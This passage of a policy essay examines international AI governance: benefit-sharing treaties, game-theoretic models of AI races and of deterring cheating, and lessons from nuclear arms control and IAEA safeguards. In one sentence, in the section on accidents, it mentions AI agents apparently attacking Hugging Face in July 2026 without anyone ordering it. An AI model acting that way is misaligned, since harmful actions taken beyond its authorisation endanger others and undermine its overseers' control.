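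| MAGIC | Signatories, open to all | No training above 10²⁴ operations outside one facility | Discoveries, later economic gains | Enforce the ban at home | Export controls on AI chips |
| Compute-cap treaty | States that ratify | No models above 10²⁴ operations | Good-faith duty to spread benefits | None tied to the benefits | None specified; suspected breaches go to the UN Security Council |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Participating states | Audits above a computing threshold | Extra inducement to join | Pass the audits | Institutes can pause development |

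The penalties are mostly severe. Expulsion or a trade ban may suit a government that secretly trains a forbidden model, but would be harsh for a late report. A working scheme would also need smaller penalties and a way to challenge them.

### An illustrative case

The following case is hypothetical. It combines parts of these designs with a limited penalty and an appeal.

State N has 20 million people and few doctors, and builds no advanced AI. It applies to a benefit-sharing scheme for software that checks chest X-rays in 200 clinics, a telephone service that identifies crop diseases, and a general-purpose model for its universities. All three run on computers abroad, so nobody in N receives the weights. In return, N agrees to keep a register of everyone who uses the general-purpose model, to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and to give no access to anyone outside the scheme.

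A year later, international inspectors and officials from another member state audit N. The medical and farming services are in order. But one university has lent its account to an unregistered foreign company, which used the model to look for security flaws in power station software. The university closed the account as soon as it found out, but N's regulator waited three weeks to report the incident.

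The scheme's secretariat suspends N's access to the general-purpose model for twelve months. It leaves the X-ray and crop services running, because neither would help anyone attack a power station and because patients and farmers had no part in the breach.

N appeals to a panel of three. N chooses one member, the secretariat chooses another, and these two choose the chair. N argues that the company deceived the university and that no attack took place. The panel agrees that N broke the reporting rule, but finds twelve months too long for a first offence. It cuts the suspension to six months, after which universities that pass a security check get their access back.

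The drawback of this outcome is that N keeps its most valuable services whatever its universities do, so it has less reason to supervise them. Cutting off the clinics as well would have been a stronger deterrent, but sick people would have suffered for a regulator's mistake. The secretariat could choose between these options only because the services ran abroad. If N had downloaded the general-purpose model, the secretariat could have done little beyond withholding updates.

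The appeal would protect N only if the supplier's government accepted the panel's decision. Washington or Beijing might refuse to let a company restore the service if it considered N a security risk. Frontier states may therefore insist on a security exception, and recipients would want it to be as narrow as possible.

### Rules that do not depend on the political system

A scheme that includes both China and the United States cannot require members to adopt either country's institutions. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies should join. He thinks the United States should promote democratic uses of AI, but he points out that the dangers cross political systems and that states may need agreements across ideological lines, as they did in the Cold War.

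One way to build such agreements is to judge outcomes instead of institutions. An auditor would check whether an unregistered user could get help with a pathogen, or whether the government reported an incident on time, but not whether the regulator was independent of the ruling party or the country held free elections. Aviation suggests that this can work, since passengers need competent safety inspectors regardless of who appoints them. Trager and colleagues note that China and the European Union have adopted policies related to the American restrictions on airlines from countries with poor oversight.

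Neutrality is easier to keep when the rules cover few dangers. O'Keefe would limit the common standards to global catastrophes and leave models without dangerous capabilities to each member's own law. Trager and colleagues also focus on public safety, but say their approach could extend to harms such as algorithmic bias. That would make neutrality harder, because governments disagree much more about what counts as unfair treatment than about keeping biological weapons from terrorists. References to "democratic values", like those Dennis and colleagues find in the G7 countries' AI process, would create a similar difficulty for China.

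Auditors can't rely on outcomes alone, however, because catastrophes may be so rare that a careless state goes years without one. They would also have to test safeguards in advance, for instance by trying to obtain forbidden help from a model. They may also need certain institutions, such as the whistleblower protection that Miotti's draft treaty requires, because employees may be the first to learn of a secret project. A government that punishes people for embarrassing it would find this rule hard to accept, even though its purpose is to control AI rather than to spread democracy.

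Surveillance is a harder case. Suppose a government receives a general-purpose model to answer citizens' questions about health, and its security police then search those questions for signs of political dissent. Under rules that cover only mass harm, the government would keep its access, and the scheme would help it repress people. If the scheme instead punished repression, members would have to agree on what repression is, and they would probably fail because their own police also watch people.

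A *purpose limit* avoids some of this disagreement. The recipient says in advance what it will use a service for, and any other use is a breach. The police search would break the rule because the government had received the model for health advice. A democracy's police would also break it if they used a model received for health advice to search for burglars, and the penalty would be the same. Auditors would not have to decide whether a target was a criminal or a dissident.

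Security exemptions could undermine this rule. Trager and colleagues exclude AI built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes, such as intelligence work. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that AI laws often exempt defence and national security, and that the rules for these areas are often unpublished. A government might therefore claim that the scheme stopped covering the service when the police took it over. The scheme could close this gap by treating the transfer itself as the breach and holding the health ministry responsible.

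Even then, a purpose limit would protect only the shared service. The police could use another model, including one that anyone can download, and pay for it with money the government saved because the health service was free. Inspectors checking for misuse might also need records of citizens' health questions, which would be a new intrusion on their privacy. Neutral rules can therefore keep a government from misusing what others share with it, but they can't make it respect its citizens' rights. Donors that want to protect those rights would have to add conditions on them, and would probably lose some of the members whose cooperation on dangerous capabilities they need.

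### Objections and replies

A country that comes to depend on a benefit-sharing scheme can end up worse off than if it had never joined. A health ministry might stop training specialists because a foreign service reads its X-rays, and then lose the service. Dennis and colleagues warn of this danger, and of contracts that forbid recipients to build competing models or use another company's computers. They say schemes will probably need ways to hold donors to their commitments, and that recipients should help design them, but they don't specify what would bind a donor government that changed its mind. Their proposal to start with internet cables, mobile networks and other basic infrastructure is a stronger answer, because a country can keep using these after the donor leaves.

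Sharing AI risks proliferation, since it could reach the people the limits are meant to stop. Dennis and colleagues accept that this harm could outweigh the benefits. They recommend narrow applications for health and farming, access through the developer's computers rather than downloads, and checks by cloud companies on what their customers are training. O'Keefe adds that benefits must remain safe if the recipient leaves the agreement, because a state that left with the chips and model weights would defeat its purpose. He offers no complete method for ensuring this, and whether one is possible is largely a technical question. Hosted services come closest to meeting this requirement, but they make recipients more dependent.

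**Donor leverage.** Frontier states could restrict trade in a technology that the market would otherwise have spread, then offer to relax the restriction in return for political favours. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended something close to this when it advised Washington to use chips as leverage in deals with "geopolitical swing states", countries that might side with either rival. Trager and colleagues would give frontier states, non-frontier states, technical experts and civil society seats on their organisation's board, so that no government could easily use it for other ends. O'Keefe wants procedures that restrain the most powerful members. These safeguards would help with the organisation's own decisions, but they would do less about trade restrictions, which national governments would still impose. The threat of losing the American or Chinese market would also remain far more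 serious than the threat of losing a small one.

Rich countries have a poor record of paying the aid they pledge. The United Nations has long asked them to spend 0.7% of national income on aid, but according to Dennis and colleagues, only five of 31 countries exceeded that target in 2023. O'Keefe says international arms control has persistently lacked money, and some poorer countries feel they benefited less from the nuclear system than it promised. He wants recipients to help write the commitments from the beginning and calls for more work on reliable funding.

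Dennis and colleagues suggest that companies make their promises legally binding before large profits arrive. Voluntary arrangements may not last. OpenAI, for example, originally capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to a non-profit, but by 2025 it was reportedly planning to abandon the cap to attract investors. An international fund that already owned shares in AI companies would be less exposed to such changes, though someone would first have to pay for the shares. Recipients could reasonably ask for money or services in advance, or for the right to suspend some of their own duties if donors stopped paying. They would still have to observe the limits on dangerous capabilities, because those capabilities would be just as dangerous if payments stopped.

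## When rival states gain by keeping an agreement: the formal theory

A government may break a treaty if it gains by cheating, even when the treaty lists duties and penalties. Game theorists study this problem by describing each state with a few numbers and working out which choice serves it best, given what the other does. The results depend heavily on the assumptions, so the source of each assumption matters.

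### A race with no agreement

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

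A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), and no team can then do better by changing only its own choice. If *µ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

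Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
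| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More competitors and more hostility make the race more dangerous. Knowledge of capabilities does too, though the reason is less obvious. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by the level of hostility, *e*. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.3 means only 30% safety. A team that knows nothing about capabilities can't cut its safety in response to a close rival, because it can't tell whether it has one.

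There are exceptions. When *µ* and enmity are both low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. When each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is high, adding teams reduces the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a later paper on military technology, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that revealing rivals' capabilities can raise or lower risk, depending on how far apart the states turn out to be. This matters for treaties because inspectors who check compliance also reveal how close the race is.

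The model's pessimistic results come largely from a few assumptions. The first AI decides everything, precautions always slow development, and the teams choose only once, with no chance to make an agreement or punish anyone for breaking it. Teams at maximum enmity also consider a disaster no worse than a rival's victory.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that last assumption. Two states choose either to pause or to race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the harm from a catastrophe can outweigh the value of winning. If both governments think the harm would be small, they race, especially when they are nearly level. If the harm is greater, each prefers a joint pause to a joint race but fears pausing alone, so either outcome can last, and which one occurs depends on trust. Sometimes the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. If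 the harm is very great, both pause even without a treaty.

Two of the paper's contributors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence. They accept that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium. People may also take more risk than such calculations would justify. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose unsafe development even at the highest level of private risk, 0.9.

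### When cheating does not pay

Let *G* be a state's gain from cheating on an agreement, *L* its loss if caught, and *p* the chance of being caught. If the state keeps its gain even when caught, its expected net gain from cheating is *G* − *pL*. Complying is at least as good as cheating when *pL* ≥ *G*, or *p* ≥ *G*/*L*.

If a state gains 10 by cheating and loses 15 when caught (9 in trade penalties and 6 in withheld benefits), inspectors must catch at least two in three violations to remove the incentive to cheat. If the benefits rise from 6 to 11, the loss becomes 20 and catching one in two is enough. Only benefits that the state would really lose count toward the loss.

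An early discovery helps more, because it can stop the cheat from getting the gain at all. Cheating then brings *G* with probability 1 − *p* and costs *L* with probability *p*, so the required chance of detection falls to *G*/(*G* + *L*):

| Gain | Loss if caught | Detection needed if the cheat keeps its gain | Detection needed if discovery stops the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 67% | 40% |
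| 10 | 20 | 50% | 33% |
| 100 | 15 | Impossible | 87% |
| 100 | 20 | Impossible | 83% |

Detection is also useless if nobody acts on it. NIPP (2026), a publication by American critics of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront opponents over breaches because it wants to protect the agreement. If inspectors catch 80% of cheats but governments punish only half of those, the effective *p* is 40%. With a penalty of 15, a cheat's expected loss is then only 6, less than its gain of 10. The penalty would have to be at least 25 to offset that gain.

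In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) applies the same reasoning to a pause between a leading country and a follower. In his example, the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an undiscovered breach 3.2, and an open race 1.0. A country caught in time returns to the race, so by cheating it risks losing 1.5 to gain 0.7. A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter it. At that detection rate, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, which a government might find hard to accept if the result could be catastrophic.

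The agreement also becomes harder to enforce over time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. In Gan's model, the follower would need 12 months to catch the leader if it began cheating at the start, but less than six if it began after two years. Inspectors therefore have to find breaches sooner, and after about 19 months the monitoring required costs more than the agreement is worth to either country. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to almost 32 months, while doubling the cost rules out the agreement from the beginning. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. Even when cooperation is possible in the model, the countries could still race if each expects the other to cheat.

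### Whom benefits can persuade

Benefit sharing looks like a weak deterrent when cheating could bring a decisive lead. In the table, when the gain is 100, raising the loss from 15 to 20 hardly changes the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. If discovery came too late to stop the gain, the donors would have to withhold benefits worth at least 91, on top of the trade penalties of 9, even if inspectors caught every cheat. It is hard to think of a package of medical software, training and computing time that the United States or China would value as much as lasting superiority over the other.

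The benefit an agreement can offer a frontier state is its rival's restraint. In Gan's example, each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, with 0.9 from a lower risk of catastrophe, 0.6 from lower development costs, and nothing from aid. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by how much the first state to defect improves its chance of winning. If verification is almost immediate, that state might have only hours to achieve something decisive. For frontier rivals, faster detection is therefore probably a better investment than larger benefits.

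A country with little chance of winning the race gains less by cheating, so benefits can matter more to it. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary 2022 model by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, examines such a bargain. The laggard stops its own research, and the leader passes on one older discovery for each new one it makes, so the gap stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The laggard gets knowledge without paying for research, the leader can be sure of finishing first, and there are fewer accidents because there are fewer experiments.

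When the prize is large, a deal in which the leader shares technology and the laggard doesn't race holds only at some gaps between them. In one worked example, it holds if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it prefers to race, and if it is three or more behind, it poses too little threat for the leader to keep sharing. Cash would not work as well. The laggard could take one large payment and race anyway. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop once it was too far ahead to catch, and the laggard would expect this. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

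Most non-frontier states cannot make that threat. They might accept benefits, but the leader needs another reason to offer them, such as preventing accidents whose effects would cross borders. In the model, a leader that expects such accidents to do enough harm will share even with a state that is far behind. This suggests that small states' bargaining power depends partly on how much harm they could do, and helps explain why their claims to benefits in draft treaties are often weak.

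### Relative gains

An agreement can make both sides richer and still fail if one of them worries that the other will gain more. This is the *relative-gains* problem. Realist scholars such as Joseph Grieco argued that it limits cooperation because no world government protects a state from a stronger neighbour. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own capability minus *ψ* times its rival's, so the rivalry matters more when *ψ* is higher.

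If a joint programme adds 4 to the leader's capability and 6 to the rival's, the leader's security rises by 1 when *ψ* is 0.5 (4 − 0.5 × 6) and falls by 2 when *ψ* is 1. In the second case, the leader refuses the programme even though it would have improved its hospitals and factories. The paper concludes that states will cut safety to the minimum, but it treats defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and loss of control as a later one. The conclusion would be weaker if both dangers were near.

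Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traces states' concern with relative gains to the constraints they face rather than to their preferences. If a rival can use its larger share to attack, a government that would otherwise welcome trade has reason to refuse it. Credible limits on military use could therefore make civilian sharing easier.

Duncan Snidal argues in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less with more than two. If A gains 5 from a deal and B gains 6, A falls one point behind B but moves five ahead of C, which gets nothing. And if A refuses, B may make the deal with C. There are chiefly two frontier states in AI, and an agreement between them matters most, so this concern could still impede it. Sharing with many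 smaller countries should be easier, and rivalry may encourage it.

The kind of benefit shared affects how much a leader worries. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Sharing computing power with a close rival could therefore undermine the agreement it was meant to support, while sharing a hosted medical service would be much less of a problem.

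Sharing proceeds might even make the race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds profit sharing to the Armstrong model. If two teams have an enmity of 1 and the winner gives the loser a third of the prize, the loser gets half as much as the winner keeps, which has the same effect as an enmity of 0.5. By this rough calculation, with *µ* = 2 and public capabilities, the risk of disaster falls from 42% to 23%. But this works only if the prize can be divided and the loser believes that a winner with overwhelming power would still pay.

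### Inspection and military secrets

Coe and Vaynman (2019) show in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that if inspections had no military side effects, two states could always find a deal, however much either could gain by cheating. They could allow perfect inspections, which would expose any breach at once, and the other state could then respond as it would have without a deal. The cheating state would be no better off than if it had never signed, and until then both would have saved the cost of arming. The prospect of a decisive lead therefore threatens an agreement mainly when cheating gives a state a head start.

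Inspectors who check a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman therefore set two requirements for a deal. Inspections must reveal enough that the reward for compliance, multiplied by the chance of detecting cheating, is at least the expected gain from arming minus its cost. They must also reveal little enough that the inspecting state does not gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the deal. For example, if deterrence requires catching 60% of breaches and the inspected state can safely allow enough access to catch 75%, a deal is possible. If it can safely allow only enough to catch 50%, there is no deal, even though both states would prefer one.

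In one of Coe and Vaynman's cases, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, but the great powers did manage to limit large warships, which they could count through espionage. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases for variety, so the cases do not measure how often secrecy was the main obstacle. But the arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

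AI looks more like the hard cases than like warships because it is dual-use. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine this difficulty for arms control in *Dual Use Deception*. An inspector who can tell a data centre's medical work from its military work may learn a good deal about both. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, so governments may accept less monitoring than in his example.

The trade-off is also harsher for a closed state. Inspectors have fewer secrets left to discover in a country where private companies own the relevant sites and the press reports freely. If the government controls the news and the army runs the sites, inspectors might also reveal corruption, economic weakness or dissent among officers. American AI companies have trade secrets to protect, but China's government would probably see more political danger in an open inspection.

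### Democracies, autocracies and broken promises

Some theorists argue that democracies make more credible commitments. Voters, courts and legislatures can punish a leader who breaks a promise, and journalists can expose a secret breach. Military alliances seem to support this. IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* notes the usual view that democracies form longer-lasting alliances and honour them more often.

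Elections can also undo a commitment. President Trump cancelled his predecessor's AI testing order, so a foreign government might expect the same to happen to an informal agreement. A treaty approved by the legislature would be harder to drop. An autocrat who expects to rule for decades can offer continuity, but there may be no court or newspaper to stop him from changing his mind, and his successor may not be bound by his promises.

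Statistical studies have reached different conclusions about whether democracies are more reliable allies. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) measured whether states intervened on an ally's behalf, rather than how many alliances they made or how long these lasted, and concluded that democracies were less reliable. The measure matters because an alliance can last thirty years without anyone having to fight for it. Gibler and Nieman, in *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, found democracies no more reliable than other states once they modelled the process of state development. The same conditions may produce both democracy and dependable alliances. Gibler and Nieman also found that alliances formed during conflict were especially unreliable, whatever the political system.

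All such comparisons have a selection problem, because a government that promises only what it already intends to do will look trustworthy. Alliances are also promises of help between friends, whereas an AI agreement would require rivals to hold back. Evidence from arms control would be more relevant. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible.

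None of this justifies excluding autocracies on the ground that they cannot keep promises. The stronger concern is access, because a closed state may be willing to comply but unable to prove it without disclosures it considers more dangerous than having no agreement.

### Companies, uncertain dangers and accidents

Most of these models treat a state as a single player that decides what its laboratories do. But a company might break an agreement without its government's knowledge, or a government might order a breach and blame a company. Market penalties could help prevent breaches. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models company races in which developers found to have ignored safety lose all their benefit because nobody adopts their products. This would not deter a laboratory whose main customer was an army. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed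 of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share a risk of disaster. They race forever if the risk is low and never if it is high, but hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back.

Governments may also disagree about the danger. Suppose a catastrophe would be five times as bad as victory would be good. A government that puts the risk at 15% expects to lose 0.75 of the value of victory by racing, while one that puts it at 1% expects to lose 0.05. Even if they had the same test results and values, the first would consider a pause essential and the second would consider it a waste. Roussel and colleagues similarly say that states act on the cost they perceive. Joint research on the risks might therefore do more for an agreement than another round of bargaining over benefits.

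Accidents are harder to fit into the theory, because the compliance condition assumes that a breach is a choice. No government ordered the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026, but a rival's inspectors might not have believed that. Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring never gives a false alarm, and Gan assumes that every finding is true. If an innocent state had a 10% chance each year of an accident or error that looked like cheating, an agreement that ended at the first alarm would have a 35% chance of lasting ten years. Forgiving every accident would be no better, because any state that cheated would claim it was an accident. Inspectors would need records of who started a system and what it was told to do, which are among the records that companies and armies least want to share.

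## The nuclear bargain: civilian technology in return for restraint

Governments have already traded civilian nuclear technology for restraint on a large scale. Their first attempt, in 1946, failed within a year. A later attempt produced a treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly backed during the Cold War, and 191 states now belong to it.

### The Baruch Plan

In a speech to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority (reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). The Authority would control the world's uranium and own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb. It would license and inspect harmless work, such as research reactors, and promote peaceful uses. Baruch wanted its scientists to lead the world in atomic research so that they could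 recognise misuse.

International ownership would have made inspection simpler. Only the Authority could have lawfully run a dangerous plant, so any such plant under national control would have been a violation, and inspectors would not have had to work out its purpose. Baruch accepted that the line between dangerous and harmless work would move, and he wanted the Authority to keep reviewing it. He also thought the public overestimated the safety of "denatured" material, which was treated to make it harder to use in weapons.

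Two of Baruch's terms caused most of the trouble. First, he wanted no country to be able to veto punishment in the UN Security Council. He estimated that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants could build a bomb within 12 months, which left no time for debate. Second, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working, so other states would have had to disclose their uranium supplies while the Americans still had the only bombs.

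Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with states first banning atomic weapons and destroying their stocks. Foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov called Baruch's plan a device for keeping the American monopoly. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, shows that the Soviet position on inspection was more flexible than it looked. A scientific adviser warned in October that Moscow seemed to oppose all verification, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but he wanted it within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. On 30 December the commission adopted a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because Moscow could block it in the Council.

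The plan's failure is usually blamed on unfair terms. According to Hatz (2025), *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and infer that rivals will not accept an AI proposal that locks in one country's lead. This is probably right, but fairer terms might have failed too. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko said four decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his bombs either. American behaviour supports the second point. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Washington was rapidly demobilising its army, feared Soviet troops in eastern Europe, and refused to give up its bombs without adequate controls.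 Civilian benefits such as cheaper electricity would not have changed either government's mind.

### Atoms for Peace and the agency with two tasks

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a more modest exchange in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. States would accept international oversight and limits on weapons development in return for peaceful nuclear technology and expertise, and would keep their own laboratories and power stations. The speech reversed the American secrecy of the 1940s, but it was also a Cold War move. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, a series that Sophia Hatz co-wrote, describes it as a way to reinforce American technological leadership and contain Soviet influence. Eisenhower's rivals still joined institutions that resulted from his offer.

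The main institution in this bargain is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and limit its military use. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), its 35-member board reserves 13 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the general conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, taking regional balance into account. The leading nuclear powers therefore always have seats, whatever their politics, but not a majority.

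Promoting a technology and inspecting its use support each other in some ways. A country with no interest in nuclear weapons has little reason to join a body that only inspects it, but it may want help with power stations. Wasil and colleagues suggest that technical experts may also prefer to work for an AI institution that does more than police others. But an agency whose success depends partly on spreading a technology may play down its dangers. In *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?*, Law and Ho (2023) ask what an AI body could learn from this arrangement. According to Hatz, they stress that diffuse, fast-changing software is much harder to monitor than nuclear material, and they think it inappropriate simply to copy an existing institution.

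### What the treaty exchanges

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which states first signed on 1 July 1968, turned Eisenhower's idea into legal duties. It divides its members into nuclear-weapon states, which had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and all the rest. The exchange is in the first six articles, as printed in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*:

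| Article | Who has the duty or right | Content |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | Give nobody nuclear weapons or control over them; do not help other states get them |
| II | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Do not receive or make nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them |
| III | Non-nuclear-weapon states; all exporters | Accept IAEA checks on all peaceful nuclear material; export only under such checks |
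| IV | All members | May use nuclear energy peacefully; must help exchange equipment, materials and information |
| V | All members | Make the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions available cheaply |
| VI | All members | Negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and disarm |

Access to civilian nuclear technology is conditional, because Article IV protects peaceful uses only "in conformity with" the promises in Articles I and II. The limits are much firmer than the benefits. A non-nuclear state had to begin negotiating its inspection agreement by a fixed date and bring it into force within 18 months. States "in a position to do so" must cooperate on peaceful uses, with consideration for developing regions, but the treaty sets no amount, deadline or body to rule on compliance with this duty. Article V is more specific about price, requiring that the charge for explosive devices exclude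 research costs.

Two other terms weaken the link between benefits and restraint. The export rule in Article III covers sales to "any" non-nuclear-weapon state, so a country can get some of the benefits without joining the treaty, as long as the material it buys is under safeguards. A member can also leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. By then it may have trained engineers and built reactors with foreign help. O'Keefe's plan for AI faces the same problem.

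### What Washington and Moscow each gained

The American and Soviet governments disagreed about property, elections, religion and the press, but both became depositaries of the treaty, together with Britain, and neither had to change its domestic system. Boudreaux and colleagues, as Hatz summarises them, argue that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons and both saw an interest in stopping more countries from getting such weapons.

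The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their nuclear weapons. Article I barred both from giving such weapons to other countries, which was valuable to Moscow because it prevented Washington from arming its European allies with them. Both superpowers faced fewer governments that might start a nuclear war. The inspections in Article III applied only to states without nuclear weapons, so neither superpower had to show its rival a military base. Any nuclear-weapon state in the treaty can also block an amendment.

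In 1946 the United States asked the Soviet Union to give up a weapon it was trying to build. By the time the two governments backed the NPT in 1968, both had nuclear weapons and were asking other countries to forgo them. The treaty is therefore good evidence that hostile powers can jointly restrain third countries, but much weaker evidence that they will restrain themselves. Article VI was meant to narrow this gap. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), nine states still had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90% of them American or Russian.

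When the superpowers limited their own arsenals, each got the other's restraint in return rather than civilian technology. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START), which Wasil and colleagues also examine, capped long-range nuclear forces. The first treaty allowed short-notice inspections and let inspectors stay permanently at certain plants, where they could check every vehicle large enough to hold a missile. Each side did much of the remaining verification by satellite. The arrangement outlived the Soviet Union but broke down over the war in Ukraine, a dispute that had little to do with missiles. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the last treaty, New START, six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026. START is probably the closer precedent for a limit on American and Chinese AI.

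### How safeguards work

*Safeguards* are the checks the IAEA uses to verify that a country is not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. The country first makes an agreement with the agency and declares its nuclear material and where it uses that material. This duty covers all peaceful nuclear activity on the country's territory or under its control, including that of private companies.

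The state then keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors check them against what they measure at each plant. If a fuel plant begins the year with 300 kilograms, receives 100 and ships 80, its books should show 320 kilograms. If inspectors measure only 318, the 2-kilogram difference may come from measurement error, material stuck in the pipes, or theft.

The agency judges how much a discrepancy matters by comparing it with the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. If that were 10 kilograms (a round figure for illustration), a discrepancy of 2 kilograms would be a reason to check the instruments. But at a plant fifty times larger, the same percentage error would be a discrepancy of 100 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Accounting alone cannot rule out diversion at large plants, so inspectors also have to watch what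 happens between measurements.

Accounts are even less useful for finding material that a government never declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had pursued a secret weapons programme alongside its declared activities. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Inspectors can check declared stock mostly by arithmetic, but to search for a hidden programme they need access to sites that a government may want to keep closed, for good or bad reasons.

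The agency cannot impose penalties itself, but if the board concludes that a state has broken its obligations, it can report the state to the Security Council. The Council can order sanctions, which each government has to apply, or authorise force. Its five permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove, so any of them can protect itself or an ally. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russian vetoes protected Syria after the chemical weapons inspectorate found that it had broken a similar treaty.

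Iran's case went through all of these stages. An exiled opposition group, not inspectors, exposed its secret nuclear programme in 2002, and the IAEA then inspected and found violations. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted limits and intensive inspection, and other governments agreed to lift sanctions. The United States left in 2018, arguing among other things that the agreement did not go far enough. Iran kept complying at first, according to IAEA reports, but reduced its compliance as American sanctions tightened. A country that received AI benefits could lose them in the same way, even if it had kept its side of the bargain.

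The dispute has since damaged the treaty. In May 2026 the members' five-yearly review ended without agreement for the third consecutive time. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the American delegate accused Iran of enriching uranium to levels with no civilian purpose, while Iran's delegate condemned American and Israeli attacks on his country. In the draft agreement, a long passage on Iran's violations had shrunk to one disputed paragraph. The members' legal duties remain in force, but Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty review*, finds them still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

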